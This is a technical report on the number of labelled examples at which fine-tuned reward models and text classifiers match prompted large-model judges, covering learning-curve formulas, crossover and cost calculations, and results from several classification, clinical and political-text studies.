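# Fine-tuning reward models on small labelled sets versus prompting large models: where the crossover in training-set size lies

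## The two approaches and how a crossover is measured

A reward model reads a response to a request and outputs a number estimating how good people would judge that response to be. Developers of language models use reward models where asking people every time would be too slow. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The same reward model can also pick the best of several draft responses.

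A rating model predicts the score a human rater would give a text, such as a teacher's mark or an expert's verdict on an argument, whether or not anyone uses the score for training. Here, "scorer" means any model that outputs a rating, a class or a preference, including reward models and rating models.

There are two ways to get a model to score texts. The first is to fine-tune an existing model, usually a small one, by continuing its training on labelled examples (texts with human verdicts attached). This changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to suit the task. The second is to prompt a large general model to judge the texts, leaving its weights unchanged. A prompted judge can be decent with no labels, while a fine-tuned scorer starts out poor and improves as labels are added. The crossover, or break-even point, is the number of labelled training examples at which the fine-tuned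 scorer becomes as good as the prompted judge.

### Building a scorer

Encoders take the least compute to fine-tune. An encoder is a model that reads a whole text and outputs a list of numbers that represents it, instead of new text. BERT, from 2018, is the classic example. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, introduced a successor, ModernBERT, with 149 million weights in the smaller version and 395 million in the larger. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by hiding 30% of the tokens and having the model predict them. It accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while many older encoders stop at 512.

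To turn an encoder into a scorer, we add a scoring head. The smaller ModernBERT represents its input as 768 numbers. The head multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to give a single score. Only the weights and the constant are new. Fine-tuning sets them and usually adjusts the rest of the model slightly too. The encoder already learned about language in its earlier training, which is why fine-tuning a model of this size on a few hundred labels can work at all.

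A small generative language model can carry the same kind of head. It reads from left to right, so only its internal state at the end of the text reflects everything before it, and Lambert describes the end-of-sequence token as the usual place to attach the head. These models often have billions of weights, which makes full fine-tuning expensive. The method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, restates the equation. In simpler letters, with W a frozen weight matrix and x its input, the layer's output becomes

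y = Wx + BAx

where A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B expands them again. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 it holds 16.8 million weights, while A and B with r = 8 hold 65,536 between them, about 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards one can add the product BA into W, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the old one. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights and a third of the memory, at a quality equal to full fine-tuning or better.

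A prompted judge needs no training. The user gives the model a rubric and the text to score, and asks for a verdict in a format a program can read. The rubric lists the criteria and explains what each score means. Lambert reprints a widely known example of a judging prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants. It instructs the model to compare two answers on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other criteria, explain itself briefly, then name a winner or a tie. It also tells the model not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers. The warning about order is justified. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites position bias of between 25% and 75% for GPT-4 and Claude judges in 2023. The paper's own human annotators preferred the second response only about five percentage points more often than the first.

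A zero-shot prompt contains instructions alone. A few-shot prompt also contains some labelled examples.

### Learning from pairs and from ratings

Human labels mostly come in two forms, and each has its own loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. One form is the preference pair: two responses to one request, with a label saying which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response wins:

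P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability or the loss, so a score has no meaning on its own. Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model whose scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7.

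The usual loss for ratings is squared error, (prediction − rating)². If the rater gave a text a 4, a prediction of 3.5 has a loss of 0.25 and a prediction of 2 has a loss of 4. A scorer trained this way keeps the raters' scale, which helps when discarding every text that scores below a threshold such as 3.

It is unclear whether ratings or pairwise preferences are more useful as training labels. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses and trained 70-billion-weight Llama models on each. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse response, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0% and the best trained from scratch on pairs scored 92.7%. The latter used a Bradley–Terry loss that took into account how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other; the plain version reached 91.5%. Training on ratings first and pairs afterwards gave 93.7%.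 They tested only one training-set size (6,766 pairs), so the scores may not be as close with 300 labels.

### Measuring agreement with people

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the scorer gives the human-preferred response the higher score. Guessing gets 50%.

Pearson correlation, which suits ratings, is the covariance of predicted and human scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every predicted score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation, so a scorer that rates every text exactly two points too high still has a correlation of 1. This error doesn't matter when the scores are used to rank texts, but it does when they are compared with a cutoff.

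When a scorer sorts texts into classes and one class is rare, plain accuracy flatters it, since "harmless" is the right answer for most posts on most sites. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving texts that get one):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 of 100 posts are harmful, and a scorer flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each one and average the results.

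Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If two raters agree on a share A of the texts, and would agree on a share C by chance given how often each uses each label, then kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C). Two raters who each call 70% of texts acceptable would agree 58% of the time by chance, so 80% actual agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. A weighted version for ordered scales penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

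Kappa between humans also gives a rough estimate of the noise ceiling, the best agreement with human labels that a scorer can be expected to reach given that humans disagree. Wang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.49 among their annotators' raw preferences. It rose to 0.88 after they kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which annotators were still far apart or had no clear overall preference. The same task can therefore look harder or easier depending on how strictly the labels were cleaned.

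### The crossover formula

A learning curve gives a scorer's accuracy or error as a function of the number of labelled training examples, n. A common model for it is a power law with a floor:

error(n) = e + a·n^(−b)

Here e is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, a sets how much error the labels can remove, and b sets how fast they remove it. Part of e comes from human disagreement, which no scorer can avoid, and part may come from the limits of a small model. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) discusses the same form and points out that the simpler version without e holds only if the error eventually goes to zero. That version does not fit ratings made by people, because their disagreement keeps the error above zero.

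Now let p be the prompted judge's error on the same test set. The crossover is the n at which the two errors are equal:

e + a·n^(−b) = p

a·n^(−b) = p − e

n* = (a / (p − e))^(1/b)

In this example, e = 0.20, a = 2 and b = 0.5, which are invented but reasonable values for a choice between two responses. The curve makes sense only from about 50 examples up, because below that it predicts an error worse than guessing. A judge that errs on 30% of pairs has its crossover at (2 / 0.10)² = 400 examples. The crossover rises to 1,600 examples at an error of 25% and to 10,000 at 22%. A judge with a 20% error has no crossover, because the fine-tuned scorer's error approaches 20% but never reaches it.

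So a modest gain in the judge moves the crossover a long way. Lowering its error from 30% to 25% quadruples the labels needed, and lowering it three more points multiplies them by about six again. The crossover depends on the gap p − e, and with b = 0.5, halving the gap quadruples the crossover. A better prompt or a newer model can halve the gap quickly, so a crossover measured against an old judge is a poor guide to the current crossover.

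The exponent matters just as much. Theory gives some support for 0.5. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that for models with a finite number of dimensions the error typically falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also arrives at 0.5, and allows much faster, exponential curves only under strong assumptions, such as a clear margin between the classes or deliberate selection of the examples to label. Measured exponents vary. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) mentions fits of 0.3 and 0.7 within one study of neural networks, and *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* describes earlier work that often found values well below 0.5. The table below shows the crossover for three exponents, with *a* chosen so that every curve passes through 40% error at 100 examples.

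| Judge's error p | b = 0.7 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 270 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 720 | 1,600 | 10,200 |
| 0.22 | 2,700 | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| 0.20 | none | none | none |

Someone who had measured only the point at 100 examples could not tell these columns apart.

The formula also treats p as a constant, which is right for a zero-shot judge with a fixed prompt. But a few-shot prompt uses labels too, and so does trying ten wordings and keeping the one that agrees best with human verdicts. The judge's error then depends on n as well, and the crossover, if there is one, is where two sloping curves meet. If 20 labelled examples in the prompt reduce the judge's error from 30% to 25%, the crossover in the worked example moves from 400 to 1,600. A fair comparison lets both approaches make full use of the same labels.

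Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured something close to this crossover, the horizontal gap between two learning curves. They fine-tuned the same 355-million-weight encoder in two ways, once with a generic head and once with the task phrased as a fill-in-the-blank prompt, on training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model with the head needed about 3,500 more examples to match the prompted one. On a smaller test of the same skill it needed about 280 more, but on a word-meaning task the prompted model needed about 420 more than the one with the head. Both models were trained on the labels, so these numbers are not crossovers with a prompted judge, but they show how much the value of a prompt, counted in labels, can vary between tasks.

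### How far a learning curve can be extrapolated

Few people can afford to label 10,000 examples to find out whether they need that many. They can instead fine-tune on a few small subsets, fit the power law to the results and use it to estimate the crossover.

The most direct test of that idea for language models comes from Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models of 100 million to 7 billion weights on translation, summarisation and instruction-following data, doubling the training set from 200 examples up to 1.6 million and training three times at each size. With plenty of data the curves followed the power law. With little data they did not: the loss fell slowly at first and then more steeply, a stretch that Lin and colleagues call the pre-power phase. It lasted longer for harder tasks and ended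 sooner for stronger models. Their explanation is that a pretrained model has in effect already seen some of the task. They add a term D for this "pre-learned data size":

loss(n) = B / (D + n^b) + e

This formula cut the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007 with the same number of fitted parameters. Setting the formula equal to p, as before, gives a corrected crossover of (B / (p − e) − D)^(1/b).

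The correction matters most when labels are few. Someone who measures a scorer at 50, 100 and 200 examples may see only the slow stretch. A plain power law fitted there will overestimate the training-set size at which the crossover occurs, so they may give up on fine-tuning too early.

Lin and colleagues also tested extrapolation. Their method keeps only the points that lie on a straight line in a log-log plot and extends that line to the full dataset. Working from an eighth of the data, the predicted and actual final losses of the 30 models correlated at 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. From 1/512 of the data, the correlations were 0.46, 0.62 and 0.91. Extrapolating eightfold therefore looks reasonable, but extrapolating several hundredfold looks risky, especially when, as they concede, every measured point lies in the pre-power phase. Their results concern the loss on generated text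 under full fine-tuning, and the accuracy of a scorer tuned with LoRA may behave differently.

The explanation for the slow phase is less settled than the evidence that it exists. In *LENSLLM*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the error in which a term shrinking as n^(−3/4) dominates at first and another power of n dominates later. The second term can dominate as n grows only if it shrinks more slowly than the first, so a curve that followed the bound would flatten where the measured curves steepen. The actual error need not follow an upper bound, so this mismatch doesn't refute the result, but it leaves the slow start poorly explained.

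*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested 24 learning algorithms on 72 carefully chosen tabular datasets and found that about 14% of the learning curves either got worse at some point as data increased or broke the pattern of diminishing returns. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple neural network. Power laws fitted the irregular curves far worse than the others. The algorithms were not language models, so the rates may not carry over. But a curve that dips and rises again can cross the judge's line more than once, and the reported crossover then depends on which crossing the study measured.

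Lambert notes that reward-model training usually makes a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting (memorising the examples instead of learning the pattern), but with 300 labels people tend to make many passes. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which studies models that search documents, criticises the existing scaling laws in its field for assuming that training uses each example once, so they cannot describe the overfitting that repetition causes.

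### Sampling error

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a finite test set. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test items)

The standard error for 75% accuracy on 200 pairs is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points. A judge with a measured error of 25% could therefore easily have a true error of 22% or 28%. In the worked example, the crossover formula gives 10,000 for the first and 625 for the second. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%, and at the lower end there is no crossover. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take nearly 1,900 test pairs, more than many of the training sets in question contain.

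Testing both scorers on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for both scorers and that shared difficulty cancels out. If both scorers are about 75% accurate on 200 pairs and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.3 points to 3.1. Related items make the estimate less precise. Several responses to one request, or several essays by one student, carry less information than the same number of independent texts. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the standard error was three times the naive one once this was taken into account. The usual formula also gives slightly narrow intervals on small test sets. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't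 Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which standard software provides.

Both approaches add randomness. A judge may give a different verdict when prompted again. Lambert mentions the common practice of setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. Miller advises against this because a judge that would have given one answer 60% of the time then gives it every time, and the variation moves into the differences between items, where repeated prompting cannot average it away. He prefers to prompt the judge several times and take the mean, or to use the model's probabilities directly. Fine-tuning on a small training set can produce noticeably different scorers from one run to the next, so Le Scao and Rush ran every configuration four times.

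### The cost break-even

Accuracy is only half of the choice. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a score from a reward model's head at about one generated token, against hundreds for a judge that writes out its comparison. A fine-tuned scorer therefore costs more up front and less per item, and the number of items at which it has paid for itself is

items scored = (labels × price per label + training cost) / saving per item

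In an invented example, fine-tuning requires 400 labels at $5 each and $100 for training, then saves $0.01 per item compared with prompting. It breaks even after $2,100 / $0.01, or 210,000 items. The calculation leaves out test-set labels because both approaches need them.

The accuracy and cost break-even points measure different things, but the number of labels links them. If a better judge pushes the accuracy crossover from 400 to 1,600 labels, matching the judge costs $8,100, and the cost break-even rises to 810,000 items. If the judge also becomes ten times cheaper to run, the saving per item shrinks to about $0.001, and the cost break-even rises to 8.1 million items. Someone scoring a few thousand essays will never reach that volume, but a platform that checks millions of posts a day passes it within days and may well choose a fine-tuned scorer that is slightly less accurate than the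 judge.

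## Text classification: break-even points on eight datasets

Sorting texts into classes is simpler than rating their quality, and researchers have built large labelled datasets for it. With these, they can fine-tune a model on 10 labelled examples, then on more and more, until it matches prompting. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2025) did this on eight datasets to measure the crossover directly in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*. The crossover given in the paper's subtitle is 100 labelled examples, but the individual results range from 30 to 9,000.

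### How the comparison worked

Pecher and colleagues held back 40% of each dataset for validation and testing. They fine-tuned two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, each with a little over 100 million weights, on subsets of the rest ranging from 10 examples to all of it. They compared these with six prompted models: Flan-T5, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-2 13B, LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The zero-shot prompt named the task, numbered the classes and gave the text. The few-shot prompt added as many labelled examples per class as the model could take in. If extra examples made a model worse, the researchers kept its best score from a smaller number, which gives few-shot prompting a slight advantage.

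The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 values for each class. Pecher and colleagues repeated fine-tuning 100 times at each training-set size, each time with a new data split, new training examples and new starting weights for the classification head. They ran most prompted models 20 times, but ran GPT-4o-mini 10 times because of its price.

The table gives the number of labels at which the best fine-tuned encoder matched the best zero-shot model. The last column allows for variation between runs. Any upper limit in that column follows from the largest proportional increase reported for zero-shot prompting, 157%.

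| Dataset | What the model decides | Classes | Crossover | Allowing for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | whether a film review sentence is positive | 2 | 350 | 900 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350 | at most 900 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 350 | at most 900 |
| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 |
| AG News | the topic of a news item | 4 | 30–40 | at most about 100 |
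| TREC | what kind of answer a question calls for | 6 | 30 | at most about 80 |
| SNIPS | what a user wants from a voice assistant | 7 | 30–40 | at most about 100 |
| DB Pedia | what kind of thing an encyclopedia entry describes | 14 | 30–40 | no change |

Few-shot prompts were harder to beat. Against them the crossover ranged from 50 labels, on SNIPS, to 9,000.

### Where the figure of 100 comes from

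No dataset in the table has a crossover near 100. Four have crossovers at 40 or below, and four at 350 or above. The median is 195, and the mean is 680, largely because of BoolQ. Even the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to one large value, is about 150.

The headline figure appears to come from a different calculation. Pecher and colleagues average the scores over models and datasets at each training-set size, then find where the averaged curves cross. Suppose that with 100 labels fine-tuning leads by 20 points on news topics, an easy dataset, and trails by 15 on yes/no questions. The averaged curves have already crossed because the lead is larger than the deficit, although fine-tuning may need thousands more labels to catch up on the yes/no questions.

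The figure of 100 in the paper's title is a fair description of the averaged curves but a poor guide for any one task. The two-class tasks SST2, MRPC and CoLA each needed more than three times as many labelled examples. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 10 to 1,000, which is closer to the results.

### Allowing for an unlucky run

Someone with 350 labels will train once or a few times, and may score below the average over 100 runs. Pecher and colleagues therefore report a second, variance-adjusted break-even point, the training-set size from which fine-tuning still performs better when the variation between runs is unfavourable. This variation is different from the sampling error of a test score. More repeats would give a more precise estimate of the average, but the runs would vary just as much.

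The adjustment typically doubles or triples the number of labelled examples. It adds 1,750 on BoolQ, but on the many-class datasets it can add a few dozen, which take an afternoon to label.

Against few-shot prompts, the variance-adjusted break-even point is sometimes not reached even with the full dataset. On SNIPS, the average curves cross at 50 labels, but the adjusted point was not reached with all 15,000. The same happened on CoLA and BoolQ. The cause is variation in the few-shot scores, which depend heavily on which examples are in the prompt. With a lucky draw, few-shot prompting does about as well as a fully trained encoder. The variation in fine-tuning almost disappears once it uses most of the dataset.

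### A small language model crosses much earlier than an encoder

Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the language models on the same prompts they used for judging. They adjusted all the weights of Flan-T5, the smallest, and used LoRA for Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. With 10 labelled examples, these models already scored close to what they reached with the full dataset, and they generally beat the larger prompted models, with exceptions such as Flan-T5 on CoLA. In this experiment, the crossover for a tuned 7-billion-parameter model was at 10 examples or fewer, but its exact position is unknown because no smaller training set was tested.

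An encoder and a small language model have very different crossovers on the same task with the same labels. A new classification head on BERT starts from random weights and has to learn from the examples what each class is, whereas a language model's prompt can include the class names.

It is less clear what the model learns from the 10 examples. With 4 examples per update and five passes over the data, it gets about 15 small updates, which seems too few to learn much about grammar or sentiment. It may be enough to learn to answer with exactly one of the listed class names, which matters when a program reads the first few words of the output and counts anything else as wrong. If so, part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers, and a prompted model whose answers were already well-formed would gain less.

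### Why some tasks need so many more labels

Pecher and colleagues identify the number of classes as the main influence, with many-class tasks needing fewer labels. They also mention whether the input is a single sentence or a pair of texts, and how much language understanding the task requires. The evidence that paired inputs matter is thin. MRPC has paired inputs but breaks even at 350 labels, the same as the two single-sentence tasks. BoolQ also has paired inputs and needs 4,250, but its passages are long and it requires question answering. BERT, the weaker encoder, failed to overtake most of the other approaches on BoolQ even with the full dataset, which fits the idea that a small encoder lacks the necessary understanding and gains it slowly from labels.

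All eight datasets were public before the prompted models existed, so those models may have seen test items during training, which Pecher and colleagues could not check. Such leakage would make prompting look better than it would be on new texts, and so raise the measured crossovers.

The effect of the number of classes seems odd. On TREC, which has six classes, the crossover comes at 30 labels, when an encoder has seen only about five examples of each class. The encoder can't be very good at that point, so the prompted models must have done badly. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it gave class names without descriptions and called TREC's abbreviation class "Expression". One of the SNIPS options appears in the paper as "Musing", presumably for music, though this may be only a misprint.

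### What happens with a better judge

The closest thing to a replication with current models suggests that the prompted side was indeed the problem. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) used Jev as the baseline. Jev is a commercial "decision model", released in September 2026, that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. It had no training on the task, so it stands in for the prompted judge. Each class had a one-sentence description.

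They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger encoder than BERT, on 100 to 5,000 labels and on the full training sets. They also tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. Their crossover is the smallest training set at which the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. The interval covers variation between training runs as well as test-set noise, so this crossover is closer to the variance-adjusted point than to the plain one. The experiment can only place each crossover between two neighbouring training-set sizes.

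| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro F1 | Crossover, DeBERTa | Crossover, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB (financial sentiment) | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 (question type) | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 (requests to a home assistant) | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 150 | 0.978 | none with 14,939 | 500–2,500, barely |

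TREC appears in both experiments. Its crossover was 30 labels in the earlier one and between 1,000 and 2,500 here. The stricter definition explains part of the gap, but the average DeBERTa curve still crosses Jev's score only at about 765 labels, roughly 25 times as many as in the earlier experiment.

The relation to the number of classes has also reversed, and more classes now go with a later crossover. Iqbal and colleagues offer two explanations and concede that their design can't separate them. The first is that a fixed number of labels spreads more thinly over more classes, so that 2,500 labels are 833 per class on the hate speech data and 17 on CLINC150. The second is that Jev happens to be excellent at recognising requests and poor at judging hate speech, and a fine-tuned model has little room to improve on Jev where Jev makes few errors.

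*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) gives some cleaner evidence that spreading labelled examples across more classes matters. It compares a ready-made model that finds personal data in text with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, fine-tuned on growing training sets. The encoder learned more slowly when it had to distinguish 17 types of personal data than when it only had to mark personal data, and it could not learn the types from about six examples each. On the simpler task, it overtook the ready-made model at 100 labelled examples in French, German and Spanish, about 500 on synthetic English text and about 1,000 on synthetic medical text. These numbers are only a rough analogue because the ready-made model is a specialised tool, not a general prompted judge.

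Having more classes seems to both raise and lower the crossover. It raises it by slowing fine-tuning, and can lower it by making a weak prompted model or a badly worded prompt fail outright. In the crossover formula, the important quantity is the gap between the judge's error and the lowest error the fine-tuned scorer can reach, so running the judge on a hundred labelled texts is a much better guide than the number of classes.

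The Qwen results support the finding that a small language model reaches the crossover with fewer labels than an encoder. With 100 labels on CLINC150, which leave 50 of the 150 classes with no examples, DeBERTa scored 76 points below Jev, while the tuned Qwen model scored 2.6 points below. But the results don't suggest that 10 examples are nearly as good as thousands. At 500 labels the tuned model was 3 to 22 points above its untuned version, and on the two assistant datasets it was still catching up with Jev between 100 and 2,500 labels. Iqbal and colleagues took answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, so an untuned model couldn't lose points by wording its answer badly. This is consistent with the suspicion that the quick gains in the older experiment came partly from learning the answer format.

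In the main experiment, Iqbal and colleagues picked the best version of each model using a separate labelled set of 498 to 2,994 texts, which someone with only 100 labels would not have. When they repeated the work with a fifth of each training set held out for this purpose, DeBERTa's score on financial sentiment with 100 labels dropped from 64.3 to 51.0, but none of its crossovers moved to a different interval. For Qwen, the crossover on CLINC150 disappeared, and the one on TREC-6 moved down to between 100 and 500 labels.

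### One prompt, and models that are no longer the best

Pecher and colleagues used one prompt format for all models. They developed it on Mistral-7B and acknowledge that it may not suit the others. In an extra test by Iqbal and colleagues on financial sentiment, the untuned Qwen3.5-4B scored 63.5 in one prompt format and 73.1 with a plain multiple-choice question. DeBERTa scored 64.3 with 100 labels and matched Jev's 75.2 at about 228 labels. If the untuned Qwen model were the judge, changing the format would move the crossover from under 100 labels to roughly 200.

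The prompted models are also weaker than the best available ones. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of it. Jev is newer but is built to be cheap. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared the first commercial decision model with 19 language models. The decision model trailed the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of macro F1, at a median cost 44 times lower.

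A better judge than Jev could remove some of the crossovers in the second table. On TREC-6, DeBERTa trained on the full dataset leads Jev by 4.9 points, so a judge 5 points better than Jev would have no crossover there. On hate speech the lead is nearly 19 points, so even a judge 12 points better than Jev would still have a crossover. Fine-tuning probably does so well on hate speech because the labels depend on the conventions of whoever wrote the guidelines, which a judge can't infer from a one-sentence description.

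*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) compares a small encoder trained on each benchmark's own labels with Gemma-4-31B, an open language model given only a prompt. Gemma scored higher on both a set of mixed decisions (0.741 versus 0.677) and CLINC150 (0.942 versus 0.937), so these comparisons, made at a single training size, show no crossover.

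The other is more surprising because it concerns sentiment, and on SST2 an encoder needed only 350 labels to beat GPT-4o-mini. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, fine-tuned encoders on 102,097 reviews to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. The smaller encoder, with 110 million weights, scored 79.1, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot 79.4. The neutral class probably explains some of the difference from SST2, and the business reviews that made up most of the data may too, although the two models were also within a point of each other on the film reviews alone. More labels would hardly have helped, but a larger encoder did. With 335 million weights and the same reviews, it scored 82.8, ahead of the full GPT-4o at 80.0. Beno also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini itself, which reached 86.7.

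### A cheaper rival

Beating a prompted judge can mean little if the judge is weak. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) fine-tuned two small decision models on between 50 and 587 labelled emails from one person's inbox, after putting the predictions in writing before any training. On the task of naming each email's type, the 4-billion-weight model got 53.3% right without training, less than the 58.5% it would have scored by always choosing the most common type. With 100 labels it got 69.6%, so its crossover with its own untrained version lies below 100 labels.

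Lucca's baseline was a logistic regression on word and letter-sequence counts, which uses no language model and runs in under a millisecond. It got 68.1% with 50 labels. With all 587 labels, the larger fine-tuned model beat it by 3.3 points on email type, mostly by recognising rarer types, but did worse on the yes/no questions that decide what the email assistant does. The test set had only 135 emails, so the 3.3-point lead amounts to four or five emails and is well within chance. Iqbal and colleagues included a similar baseline, which overtook Jev only on hate speech. This kind of baseline costs almost nothing to try before paying for a larger model.

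### Clinical notes

Prompted models start with less of an advantage on medical text, since hospital notes are private and full of local shorthand. In *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025) used models to determine from a doctor's note whether a patient with epilepsy had been free of seizures since the last visit or for the past year. Of 1,000 notes by epilepsy specialists, each labelled by three people, they used 700 for training and 300 for testing. They fine-tuned a medical version of BERT on training sets that grew by 70 notes at a time and compared it with zero-shot Llama 2 13B.

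BERT was worse than Llama 2 up to 140 notes and significantly better only from 420, so the crossover lies between those sizes. With all 700 notes, BERT reached 84% and Llama 2 reached 74%. Llama 2's score came from the best of four prompts, which gave the date of the note in a separate message. The other three scored between 50% and 62%, and BERT would have needed fewer notes to beat them. The prompt that asked the model to reason step by step scored lowest, and adding three, five or eight labelled examples to the best prompt did not improve its score.

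The crossover also depended on who wrote the notes. Ojemann and colleagues tested both models on 100 notes by neurologists who did not specialise in epilepsy. Llama 2 stayed at 76%, while BERT, trained on all 700 specialist notes, fell to 67%. On notes by doctors outside neurology, the difference was too small to tell which model was better. A crossover measured on texts similar to the training set may therefore disappear on texts from a new source. In that case, the fine-tuned model needs labels from the new source rather than more from the old one.

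Prompting saved few labels in a study of brain-scan reports, *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*. At the one training size compared, encoders that were first trained further on the hospital's own reports consistently did better than Llama 3 70B prompted with six labelled examples. Reworking the prompt had raised a smaller model's balanced accuracy (the average recall over the classes) from 86.4% to 94.9%, and small changes in wording then lowered the large model's score by up to 2.3 points. The researchers needed 436 labelled reports to choose the prompt and another 828 to test the result. The 436 alone exceed the zero-shot crossover on seven of the eight datasets that Pecher and colleagues used. Fine-tuning needs validation and test labels too, so this doesn't favour either approach, but it does mean that a reliable prompted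 judge usually needs labelled data.

### From classes to degrees

These results all concern classes, but most quality judgements come in degrees. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest social science study that uses a scale instead. It uses three sets of political texts in which trained online workers had judged which of two survey answers expresses more fear of immigration, which of two campaign advertisements is more negative, and which of two statements in a congressional hearing is more like grandstanding.

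Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, ModernBERT and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 to 2,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, as one would train a reward model. They also prompted Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters to rate each text from 1 to 9. The ratings these models gave directly clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Averaging all nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked better, and fine-tuning was compared against these averaged ratings.

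With as few as 1,000 pairs, fine-tuned models could match or exceed the prompted ones, including some a hundred times their size. In the favourable cases, the crossover is therefore at or below about 1,000 pairs. These pairs can be drawn from far fewer than 1,000 texts. The immigration set has only 234 training texts, so each would appear in eight or nine of the 1,000 pairs. DeBERTa needed more data when trained on scores instead of pairs, even though the scores came from the same human comparisons. The prompted models here are from 2024, and a stronger judge would raise this crossover, as it did for TREC.

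## Chat responses: reward models trained on thousands to millions of comparisons

A reward model for a chat assistant has to judge responses to almost anything a user might ask. Public datasets contain millions of comparisons between such responses, and developers usually train on all the good ones they can get. As a result, many studies test finished reward models against prompted judges, but few report learning curves. Most of the evidence in this section compares the two approaches at one training-set size, though some of it bounds the crossover.

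### How many comparisons it takes to beat chance

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to manage with few labels in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before fine-tuning, they added a stage called preference-model pretraining, which trained the model on about 8.3 million public pairs built from Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. They then fine-tuned it on small sets of pairs for seven tasks, including choosing the better summary and judging whether an action is morally acceptable. With 500 task pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about 1 billion weights but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. These results don't establish the minimum number of pairs needed to beat chance.

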